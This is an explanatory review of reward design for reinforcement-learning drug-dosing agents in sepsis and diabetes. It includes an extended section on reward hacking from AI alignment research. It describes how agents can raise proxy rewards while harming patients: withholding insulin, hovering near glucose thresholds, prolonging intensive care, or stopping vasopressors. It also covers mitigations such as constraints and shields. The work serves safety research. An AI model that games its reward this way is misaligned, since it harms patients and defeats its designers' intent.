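The cap on the lactate term also changes the goal. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump lowers the reward by 2.0 and the four falls raise it by 6.1, so the agent gains 4.1 from an episode that left the patient no better off. If lactate had stayed at 2, the agent would have gained nothing. Without discounting, a gain of 4.1 equals the reward for raising the chance of survival by 14 percentage points. Because of the cap, the agent also gets three times as much reward when lactate falls from 6 to 2 over four windows as when it falls that far in one.

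Raghu and colleagues don't report a policy that exploited this flaw, and doctors' doses rarely give an agent such precise control over lactate. A designer could still easily avoid the flaw by capping a score for the *level* of lactate, using that score as a potential, and setting it to zero at the end of the episode, so that the rewards and penalties for changes in lactate would cancel.

The SOFA score creates a second problem because, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. This makes sense to a doctor, since a patient who needs a lot of vasopressor is very ill. But an agent that chooses the dose can improve the score at once by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure then falls. The survival part of the reward would eventually count against that choice, but it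 is the part the agent has most trouble learning from.

### Do the sepsis policies work?

Raghu and colleagues compared their policy's doses with the ones doctors gave. Among moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest when the two doses matched and rose as the difference between them grew. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the policy. Doctors give unusual doses to patients who are doing badly, so a policy that recommended only ordinary doses could produce the same pattern without helping anyone.

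A better dose could matter most for the sickest patients, but among those with SOFA scores above 15, outcomes weren't best when doctors' doses matched the policy's. Raghu and colleagues attributed this partly to how few such patients the records contained, and suggested that doctors might not want to rely on the policy for them.

Doctors usually start with one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and add a second, vasopressin, if the first isn't enough. The newer OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning only to decide when to add vasopressin. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. A single decision like this is easier to learn, and much easier to test, than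 a full schedule of fluids and drugs.

*ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes the estimated reduction in deaths as larger than expected and advises caution. Randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is consistent with no benefit. Those trials mainly tested whether to give the drug rather than when to start it, so an effect of timing remains plausible.

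*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (VASSPR) trial describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4. The trial should show whether starting early is better on average, but not whether the OVISS policy picks the right moment for each patient.

### Learning which treatments to avoid

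Patient records that are too limited to identify the best treatment may still be enough to identify bad ones. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for dead-ends, states from which a patient will die whatever the doctors do. These states lie outside what Massiani and colleagues call the viability kernel.

Their reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, with γ set to 1 so that a delay doesn't shrink this terminal penalty. The best possible expected return after a treatment is minus the lowest achievable probability of death. If that return is −0.8, the patient has at least an 80% chance of dying even with the best care from then on. A dead-end has a value of exactly −1. The size of the penalty needs no tuning because the agent has no other reward to trade against it.

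Fatemi and colleagues turn this value into a limit on any policy. If Q is the value of treatment a in state s, the policy may choose that treatment with a probability of at most:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q(s,a)$$

The policy can therefore choose a treatment with a value of −0.8 no more than 20% of the time. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, checks the first.

They trained both networks on sepsis records and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. In practice, estimates rarely reach −1, so they gave a patient a red flag when the first network's median value across treatments fell below −0.25 and the second's fell below 0.75. About a third of the patients who died stayed flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

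Early warnings were much less certain. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If these percentages apply to the whole test group, they amount to about eight patients who died and five who lived. Those survivors can't have been in a true dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a red flag as a true dead-end, and intend the flags to prompt a doctor's attention.

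They also found that vasopressor and fluid doses rose sharply in the hours before a flag, and that the network rated other available treatments as safer. They suggest the treatment may have contributed to the decline. Their best argument is that survivors and non-survivors looked similar until then. But the decline may instead have led to the higher doses, since doctors raise doses when they see a patient getting worse.

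"Death" in this study includes cases where staff withdrew life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, nearly all of those patients die, and the condition looks like a dead-end even if more treatment would have saved some of them. This kind of error is especially hard to detect from the records.

### Choosing an insulin reward from records

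Insulin records have an advantage over sepsis records because glucose readings arrive every few minutes. Beolet and colleagues used 6.9 million steps of data to compare possible rewards before training. For each patient and day, they added up what each reward would have given, then checked how closely the totals correlated with time in range and time below range. The Magni risk and a triangular reward correlated least with these measures.

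For the Magni risk, this result is partly due to the data. The patients spent 30.3% of their time above range and only 1.3% below it, so their time in range depended almost entirely on how often their glucose was high. A rise from 175 to 185 mg/dL takes a patient out of range but barely changes the Magni risk. The poor correlation therefore confirms that minimizing the Magni risk is a different goal from maximizing time in range, but it doesn't show which goal is better for the patient.

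A good correlation isn't enough either, because the test measures only whether a reward ranks days as clinicians would, not whether an agent can learn from it. The binary reward matches time in range exactly, yet it was the one that gave the agents too little information about high glucose.

For the personalised agents, Beolet and colleagues used the stepped reward from *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested their general agents on simulated patients:

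| | In range | Below 70 | Below 54 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 69.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 26.5% |
| TD3-BC | 74.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 22.9% |
| BCQ | 70.4% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 25.7% |
| CQL | 57.8% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 32.3% |

The choice of algorithm had a large effect on safety. Conservative Q-learning produced the most episodes of low glucose. The "conservative" in its name refers to its value estimates rather than to glucose control.

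Each of these agents could give at most 10 units an hour, while an ordinary calculator set the meal doses and a separate rule stopped all insulin when a simple forecast predicted low glucose. The small amount of time spent below 70 therefore reflects that rule as well as the reward.

### When averaging hides the danger

Most studies of hospital records first convert irregular measurements into equal time windows. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline studies in medicine and found that 43 did this. Sepsis studies, including those by Komorowski, Raghu and Fatemi, often use four-hour windows.

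Averaging can hide the event that a safety threshold is meant to detect. If a patient's glucose is 50 for one hour and 130 for the next three, the four-hour average is 110, which is close to ideal.

Grouping records into time windows can also reverse cause and effect. In the intensive-care records, staff typically responded to a low reading within 8 minutes and to a high one within 14. To keep later readings out of the agent's input, researchers often pair each window's dose with the readings from the window before. If a low at 1:00 and the decision to stop insulin at 1:08 fall in the same window, the low appears to come after the decision. A penalty for the low would then count against stopping the insulin, even though stopping it was right. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the pairs they examined.

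They measured the damage in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients, where the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions with regular intervals. The reward combined a glucose risk score with a penalty of 10,000 for ending an episode early. (They call the score the Magni risk, but its constants come from the Kovatchev formula.)

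With four-hour windows, every agent did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings. The usual way of evaluating a policy from records relied on the same distorted data, so it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved. Only 3 of the 50 studies had tested their policy prospectively in people, so most would not have revealed the error. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, where staff check patients more often when they deteriorate, instead of at random times.

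*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis agent that chooses both the doses and when to reassess the patient, with a fixed limit on the number of reassessments. Lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L, so at each check the agent has to keep it far enough below that limit that it is unlikely to cross it before the next check.

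They trained and tested it in a simulator built from the records of one representative patient. With eight equally spaced reassessments, an algorithm designed for such limits kept lactate within bounds in only 0.6% of runs. When it could also choose the timing, it did so in every run.

The limit was needed because an agent could increase its reward by withdrawing the vasopressor. The reward is based on a modified SOFA score, to which a high vasopressor dose adds as many as 4 points, and it subtracts a further penalty for using the drug. Blood pressure appears in neither the reward nor the agent's state, so the harm from withdrawal would show only once other organs or lactate got worse. The average scores of all eight methods differed by only about 1 point, less than a change in vasopressor dose could produce by itself.

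The limit is also loose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and that mortality is much higher above 4. Lactate averaged 6.2 under the policy that stayed within the limit in every run.

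## How can an agent score well on a dosing reward and still harm the patient?

A dosing reward is a *proxy reward*, a number the designer can calculate that stands in for the patient's health, which nobody can write down as a formula. *Reward hacking* happens when an agent raises the proxy in a way that makes the real goal worse. Raghu and colleagues' sepsis reward makes this possible, since an agent could let a patient's lactate jump and then collect a larger bonus for bringing it down slowly.

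Reward hacking is hard to measure in a hospital because the real goal has no score. Researchers therefore train the agent on one reward function and judge it by another, which they define as the true goal. Much of this work belongs to AI alignment, a field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Insulin dosing is one of the field's standard test cases.

### The same task with the goals swapped

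Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on Fox and colleagues' simulated patients to minimise a glucose risk score. This score was a proxy for the true goal of keeping down the expected cost of treatment, as a patient who struggles to pay for care might want. They counted $1,350 for each emergency visit for low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin, and varied the size of the neural network. Larger networks lowered the risk score further, but they gave more insulin and the treatment cost more overall.

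One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Five extra units a day cost $1.60, so a policy that gives them has to prevent at least one visit every 2.3 years to recover that cost. The larger networks' extra insulin evidently cost more than the visits it prevented.

Most doctors wouldn't call this a failure, because the patient's risk went down. The experiment shows that an agent can increase a cost that its reward leaves out, and that a more capable agent may increase it further. It gives no evidence that minimising a risk score makes glucose control worse. The change was gradual, but in some of Pan and colleagues' other tasks, such as traffic control, behaviour shifted abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Abrupt shifts are harder to catch in testing.

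In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) swapped the two goals. They trained their agent on cost, and the true goal was health, measured by the Magni risk. The agent scored −599,000 on the true goal, compared with −72,600 for the comparison policy, a network that imitates a conventional controller, and −43,400 for an agent trained directly on the true goal.

An episode in this task lasts 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days. If the score is a plain sum of the risk at each step, the three average risks per step are 12.6, 7.5 and 104. A steady glucose of about 590 mg/dL would give a risk of 104.

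The cheapest treatment was too little insulin. If the cost works as in Pan and colleagues' version, it includes emergency visits for low blood glucose but nothing for high blood glucose, so withholding insulin saves money on both insulin and emergency visits. No designer would program a real pump to save money this way, and the result doesn't show that the rewards in actual use are this easy to hack. But a dosing reward that penalises only lows, like the one in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, gives the agent the same reason to withhold insulin.

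The "true" goal is also a proxy, called true only because the researchers chose it. The Magni risk gives moderately high blood glucose only a small penalty, so an agent could get an excellent score in this experiment and still leave a patient's glucose higher than a doctor would like.

### When does a reward count as a proxy?

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that leaves out rewards that were never sensible. An agent trained to *maximise* a patient's risk would do terribly, but that would be a bad reward rather than a hacked one. They therefore start from a *base policy*, an existing way of acting such as the imitated controller. A reward R̃ is a proxy for the true reward R if the two are correlated over the situations and doses that occur under the base policy:

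$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{base}}(\tilde{R}, R) = \rho > 0$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy. The cost-trained agent, with a true reward of −599,000, clearly meets this definition.

Cost counts as a proxy for health here, probably because controllers give more insulin when glucose is high. In a controller's records, low spending therefore tends to coincide with healthy glucose. That correlation depends on the controller's behaviour. If an agent withholds insulin to save money, low spending coincides with very high glucose instead.

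A strong correlation between a reward and the intended outcome in existing records is therefore only weak evidence that the reward is safe to optimize. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking in tasks where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. Beolet and colleagues tested candidate rewards by checking how closely each one tracked time in range in patient records. Their test has the same limitation, because the records cover days when the existing controller was in charge, and a new policy will produce different days.

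The definition is also lenient by medical standards. True reward is an average, so a policy that does better than the base policy on most days but occasionally causes fatally low blood sugar might not count as hacking.

### Why similar doses can lead to very different glucose

The proxy reward is most reliable in the situations that the base policy produces, so one remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from that policy. The penalty can be based on how much the two policies' doses would differ for the same patient at the same moment. Alternatively, it can be based on differences in *occupancy*, the share of time that patients spend in each state, or each combination of state and dose, under each policy.

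Laidlaw and colleagues tried both, with penalties of different strengths. The table gives the true scores from the runs that used a formula called χ² (chi-squared) to measure the difference. The base policy scored −72,600, so any score above that is an improvement.

| What the penalty keeps close | Weakest penalty tested | Best penalty | Strongest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | −580,700 | −74,800 | −74,800 |
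| States (recent glucose and insulin) | −484,200 | −54,700 | −57,100 |
| States and doses together | −164,000 | −47,600 | −113,300 |

Penalizing the agent for choosing doses unlike the base policy's never helped. With a weak penalty the agent still hacked the reward, and with a strong one it did no better than the base policy. A different formula for comparing doses did slightly better, at −73,400, but still below the base policy. Penalizing differences in both states and doses closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true goal.

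Comparing doses fails because small differences add up. Suppose a policy gives 0.02 units less than the base policy every five minutes. The two policies are hard to tell apart on any single dose, but after a day the patient is almost 6 units short, and glucose keeps climbing. In Laidlaw and colleagues' plots, a policy that was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

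They also proved that almost no penalty on dose differences can guarantee an improvement, whatever its strength or formula. In their counterexample, a base policy has a small chance at each step of taking an action that leads permanently to a worse state, and a second policy has twice that chance. If the chances are 1% and 2% and γ is 0.99, the two policies are nearly identical at every step, but the discounted share of time spent in the worse state is about 50% under the first and about 66% under the second.

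Algorithms that learn from patient records, such as batch-constrained Q-learning, usually restrict doses as well. These algorithms have the same weakness in principle, but Laidlaw and colleagues left testing them to future work.

Their own method, which penalises differences in occupancy, maximises:

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2} \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{\mu(s)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s)} - 1$$

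J is the policy's average proxy reward (with later steps discounted), and μ(s) is the share of time it spends in state s. Dividing by the base policy's share makes it very expensive to spend time in states that the base policy rarely visits. Here is a simplified case with only three states:

| | Below 70 | 70 to 180 | Above 180 | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5% | 70% | 25% | 0 |
| Modest improvement | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0.04 |
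| Very little insulin | 0% | 10% | 90% | 2.25 |

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the true reward must improve if the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, is larger than:

$$\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the modest improvement needs a gain of only 0.08, while the low-insulin policy needs 0.65. The low-insulin policy's figure would be far larger with exact glucose values instead of three broad bands, because the base policy would almost never let glucose reach 590.

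The penalty also discourages good changes. A policy that always kept the patient in range would have a χ² of 0.43, more than ten times that of the modest improvement. If the base policy is poor, the penalty would therefore limit how much the agent improves on it.

The bigger practical problem is choosing λ. The table's best results use the λ that gave the best *true* score, which a designer with only a proxy could not measure. Multiplying that λ by five produced a policy worse than the base policy. The theory sets λ from the correlation ρ, but measuring ρ also requires knowing the true goal.

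Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, account for this uncertainty in training. They consider every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy, and maximise the score under the worst of them. On the glucose task and three others, this improved the worst-case score while staying competitive on the true reward. The method still requires a value for ρ, but they chose it without using the true reward, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case score.

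Both methods use a neural network to estimate how unusual each state is compared with the base policy. Liu and colleagues report that on the glucose task, these estimates were never very high under any policy. They suggest that the network may have been undertrained, or unable to recognise rare events that the base policy never produces. A fatal glucose low is such an event, so the penalty could be weakest when the patient most needs protection.

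### Repairing a reward from comparisons

A designer can correct the reward instead of restraining the agent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to the proxy reward. They train an agent on the current reward, run it alongside a reference policy, and ask which of two courses of treatment is better. They then adjust the correction to fit the answers and train again.

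When the proxy ranks two courses wrongly, the method could raise the score of the better course or lower the score of the worse one. The training rule favours lowering, on the assumption that most hacked rewards score bad behaviour too highly. It leaves the reward unchanged where the proxy already ranks the two courses correctly.

They tested the method on Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose task, again starting from the cost proxy. It needed fewer comparisons to learn a good policy than methods that build a reward from scratch or repair the proxy in other ways. It worked even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. This is promising because the starting reward was so poor.

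However, the answers to the comparisons came from the true reward, not from people. Each round used 1,521 pairs. A clinician who spent one minute on each pair would need about 25 hours per round, and each record covers almost seven days of glucose data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this many expert judgments would be prohibitively expensive.

The simulated answers also differ from a clinician's because they use a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step. If risk is steady, about 94% of the weight in each comparison falls on the first day. A dangerous low on the third day would hardly affect the answer, whereas a clinician would probably consider it the most important thing in the record. After a simulated death, every later reward is zero, which is the best possible value when rewards are minus a risk score. Unless the true reward penalises death separately,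 some answers could rank a patient who died above one who lived with poor control.

The repaired reward was still hackable. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on it for much longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse on the glucose task, though it stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks. They recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair, which avoids the decline but leaves the reward hackable.

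### Hovering just inside a limit

A designer can find some exploits from the reward formula alone, before any training. *Hovering* is one of them. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) uses a simulated diabetes task in which the reward depends only on time outside the target range:

$$R = -3\,T_{<70} - 2\,T_{>250} - T_{180\text{–}250}$$

Each T is the time spent in that glucose band during one step. The reward is flat across the target range, so an agent that can predict glucose exactly gets no extra reward for keeping it well above 70 mg/dL. Suppose the agent learns to hold a simulated patient at 75. If a real patient's glucose varies around that level with a standard deviation of 10, it will be below 70 about 31% of the time.

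An agent that causes low glucose during training would learn to keep some margin, but other terms in a reward can push glucose toward an edge of the target range. If each unit of insulin carries a small penalty, for example, the agent can save insulin by letting glucose drift up to 179 mg/dL without incurring a glucose penalty.

Hovering near a threshold is only a prediction for insulin agents. It would be easy to miss, since a patient who spends all day at 72 or 179 mg/dL has a perfect time in range. A histogram of glucose values would reveal it.

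The same reward could also miss an episode of low glucose completely if a designer applied it to real patients. Each night is a single eight-hour step, and the reward estimates the time in each band from ten points interpolated between the first glucose value and the last. If a patient went to bed at 110, fell to 50 at three in the morning and woke at 110, the agent would lose no reward. This too is a prediction from the formula.

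### Indifference once the score stops changing

When a reward saturates, the agent may stop distinguishing bad outcomes from worse ones. In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is −1 for any glucose above 300 or below 30. The agent therefore receives the same reward for a patient at 310, who needs more insulin, as for a patient at 25, who may be dying.

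Suppose the first patient's glucose would stay at 310 for three hours without an overdose, while an overdose would lower it steadily to 25 over the same period. Staying at 310 earns −36 over the 36 steps. The overdose earns about −9.7, because glucose passes through the target range on the way down. If glucose then stays at 25, each further step earns the same reward as a step at 310, so on these numbers the overdose still earns the higher total reward.

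This is a prediction, and the design's limit on doses makes it unlikely. The agent can only choose among fixed rates up to twice the patient's usual background insulin, which may be too low to cause such a fall. A designer who reused the reward with larger doses would lose this protection.

Agents that Beolet and colleagues trained on the binary reward showed a milder form of indifference, sometimes leaving glucose high after meals. The flat reward is one possible cause of such behaviour, but the training simulator may be another. They point to an earlier agent, trained in a simulator, that kept background insulin low while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL throughout the period after a meal. They suspect this happened because glucose in the simulator doesn't level off after a meal as it can in real patients. An agent trained there could learn to wait for glucose to fall, even when a real patient's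 glucose would not.

### Stretching out the treatment

As with sedation, paying for every stable hour gives an agent a reason to prolong any treatment that is supposed to end, unless the reward for finishing is large enough. Suppose it gets b for each stable hour and a one-off reward of B when the patient is discharged. Waiting one more hour before discharge is worth it whenever:

$$b + \gamma B > B \qquad\text{or}\qquad B < \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

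With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discharge reward has to be above 100 to remove the incentive to wait. A designer who set it at 15, thinking 15 times the hourly reward was generous, would be rewarding the agent for keeping a recovered patient in intensive care.

There is some indirect evidence that this happens. *medR* compared rewards for treatment policies learned from hospital records. Simple combinations of hourly and final rewards often produced policies that scored well on survival but badly on another of its measures. On the ventilation and kidney-support tasks, these policies also had low estimated returns. *medR* interprets this as reward hacking, in which the agent collects stability bonuses by keeping patients safe without moving them toward discharge. These are estimates from past records, so no patient stayed longer because of these policies. A policy could also have scored badly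 for other reasons.

*medR*'s own reward is based on changes in a potential, so keeping a patient in the same state yields almost no reward, and a time-dependent factor penalises delay. Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes largely avoids the problem because treatment is lifelong, so the agent can prolong it only by keeping the patient alive.

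## Should safety limits be penalties, constraints or separate checks?

A penalty lowers the agent's return when it causes harm, but the agent may still risk fatally low blood sugar if the rest of the return makes up for it. A designer who wants a limit instead of a trade-off can build a constraint into the training problem. Alternatively, a separate check, called a shield, can review each dose before the patient receives it.

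### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the harm apart. The reward adds up to the return as usual, while a separate cost, such as time below 70 mg/dL, has its own total. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest average return, J(π), among those whose average cost, J_C(π), stays within a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

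Many algorithms solve this by turning the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)\right]$$

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

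Suppose an agent can choose among five insulin policies, from cautious (A) to aggressive (E), and glucose may be below 70 mg/dL for at most 4% of the time. The last three columns show each policy's score if every percentage point of time below 70 subtracts 1, 2 or 5 points from its percentage of time in range.

| Policy | In range | Below 70 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
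| A | 60% | 0.5% | 59.5 | 59 | 57.5 |
| B | 70% | 1.5% | 68.5 | 67 | 62.5 |
| C | 76% | 3% | 73 | 70 | 61 |
| D | 80% | 5% | 75 | 70 | 55 |
| E | 82% | 8% | 74 | 66 | 42 |

With a weight of 1, the agent picks D and breaks the limit. With a weight of 5, it picks B, which is more cautious than the limit requires and gives the patient 6 points less time in range than C. The designer can't work out the right weight in advance, because it depends on how the patient responds to insulin.

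A Lagrangian method finds the weight by adjusting it repeatedly. Suppose the weight starts at 1, and each update raises it by 0.3 for every percentage point over the limit or lowers it by 0.3 for every point under. Policy D is one point over, so the weight rises to 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 and then 2.2. At 2.2 the agent switches to policy C, which is one point under, so the weight falls back to 1.9.

From then on, the agent alternates between D and C. On average the patient spends 4% of the time low and 78% in range, which meets the limit and beats C alone. But if training stops while the weight is 1.9, the final policy is D, which breaks the limit. The weight can settle when small changes in it produce small changes in the policy, but nothing guarantees this.

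### Goals that no fixed reward can express

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem can arise in very simple tasks. In its example, an agent moves between a middle location and two outer ones. From the middle it has to move to one of the outer locations, where it can stay or go back. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outer location, and otherwise as much as possible in the middle. An agent that chooses between its two options at random spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

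No fixed weights lead an agent to this policy. Suppose a step in the middle earns 1 and a step in each outer location earns that location's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the other two locations. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that location forever. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same.

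Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them after training, so each multiplier measures how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run with a near-optimal return. An insulin agent built this way would dose aggressively until the patient had too many lows, then cautiously until the average recovered. This would satisfy a limit on the long-run average, but a clinician might not accept that a good week justifies more lows the next.

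Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that if a single reward must rank all policies in the order the designer wants, it can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. A constraint isn't a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to favor the better of two imperfect ones.

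For example, among the five insulin policies, a designer with a 4% limit wants C ranked above B because both meet the limit and C has more time in range. The designer also wants A ranked above D because D breaks the limit. The first preference requires a weight below 4 and the second requires a weight above about 4.4, so no weight satisfies both.

Skalse and Abate also show that, with γ at 0.5 or higher, an ordinary reward can't reproduce the standard forms of risk aversion, including the exponential form that Jonnalagadda and colleagues used to give bad returns extra weight. Whether a risk is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, but an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action.

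Other goals concern what *could* happen, such as limiting active insulin so that stopping the pump could always prevent low blood sugar. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can write a reward for such a goal in any one environment, but generally not one that works in every environment. Each patient is in effect a different environment, so a reward that enforces this rule for one patient could allow too much insulin for another.

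These results don't rule out a reward that produces a safe policy. For any policy that always gives the same dose in the same state, some reward makes it the best one. But the designer might need to know the policy before writing that reward.

Adding the cost so far to the state also helps. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this and penalises the agent when the cost exceeds the limit. With a limit of 4% of the day, or about 58 minutes, an insulin agent could track how many of those minutes it had used and dose more carefully as they ran out. This method can limit the average cost, the chance of a high cost, or the average cost in the worst cases. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces an earlier design's infinite penalty for crossing the limit with a bounded one based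 on changes in a potential function.

### The limit still has to come from somewhere

Choosing the limit for a constraint can be hard, as choosing a penalty weight is, but some limits are easier to justify than any weight. For example, spending less than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL is a published clinical goal, while no guideline specifies how many percentage points of time in range one percentage point of low glucose is worth.

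That advantage disappears when the cost is a weighted score, like the one Kwon and colleagues use. Their limit of 100 per day, which they don't explain, is loose. A patient whose glucose stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would have a total cost of about 99, and one who stayed at 64 mg/dL would have a total of about 91. A policy could therefore meet the constraint without the patient ever being in range.

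A limit on an average can also hide the patients who are worst off. If nine patients spend 2% of the time low and a tenth spends 20%, the average is 3.8%, which meets a 4% limit. In *RES-MR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with software that recommends drug combinations. They argue that one limit for everyone is too strict for robust patients and too loose for frail ones, so their system sets a personal limit from each patient's records.

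Scoring safety separately from reward is useful even when the safety limit is debatable, because a higher reward then can't hide worse safety. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated treatment tasks, scores the two separately for both sepsis and acute low blood pressure.

### A guarantee that lows won't increase

A designer can avoid choosing an absolute limit by using the patient's current treatment as the baseline. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues do this for the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. Their algorithm starts from records of days under an initial policy and looks for a better one. With r′ as the separate reward that counts only lows, the algorithm has to satisfy:

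$$\Pr\left(\mathbb{E}[r' \mid \text{new policy}] \ge \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \text{initial policy}]\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The algorithm has at most a δ chance of returning a policy that makes lows worse on average. An ordinary constraint limits a policy's average harm, but not the chance that a bad policy looks good because the data are limited.

The algorithm uses statistical tests to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Suppose δ is 5% and a new policy is estimated to reduce time below 70 by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.8. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the change is −1 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about +0.3, so the policy might increase lows and the patient stays on the initial one. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and move the bound to about −0.3, so the new policy would pass.

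Thomas and colleagues compared this method with a standard algorithm in 200 simulated trials. The standard algorithm often returned policies that increased lows, even though its reward penalised them. The constrained algorithm returned no such policies, though 200 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

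The guarantee is only relative to the initial policy. If a patient already spends 8% of the time low, a new policy that leaves this unchanged can still pass. The guarantee also applies to one update at a time. With δ at 5%, ten independent updates could have up to a 40% chance of including at least one that makes lows worse. The data also have to represent the patient's future, so the guarantee may not hold during an illness or a growth spurt.

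### Safe on one patient, unsafe on the next

Constraints on a simulated patient have the same weakness, and Kwon and colleagues measured how serious it is. They tested eight algorithms designed for constrained problems, including PPO-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each training update to keep the policy within its constraints. The tests covered children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, or type 2 diabetes without one. For each of these nine groups, they trained every algorithm on a single virtual patient and tested the resulting policy on nine others.

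Seven of the eight algorithms achieved more than 80% time in range and an average Kovatchev risk below 5 on the training patients. On new patients, none of the seven met either standard. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points; CPO's, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had only 37% time in range even on its training patients.

The experiment doesn't show that constraints transfer worse than penalties, because Kwon and colleagues didn't include an algorithm trained on reward alone, which might have lost just as much. Training on one patient is also an extreme case, chosen because data on a real patient would be scarce. Policies trained on many patients might lose less but fit each one less closely. But the result shows that meeting a constraint in training is little evidence that a policy will meet it on a patient with different physiology.

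### Checking each dose against a forecast

To recover some of that loss, Kwon and colleagues added a predictive shield that works without retraining the policy. A neural network forecasts glucose over the next two hours and adapts to each patient using recent data. At each step, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy ranks highest, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts the result. The shield penalises any pair that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL or above an upper threshold. If glucose is already below 60, it steers the agent toward rescue carbohydrates and away from insulin.

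The 80 mg/dL threshold leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit. If the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high, then for any dose the shield permits:

$$\text{true glucose} \ \ge\ \text{forecast} - 10 \ \ge\ 80 - 10 \ =\ 70$$

If the forecast is that accurate with probability at least 1 − α, glucose stays at or above 70 over the two hours with at least the same probability. The proof is sound, but the guarantee depends entirely on the forecast's accuracy.

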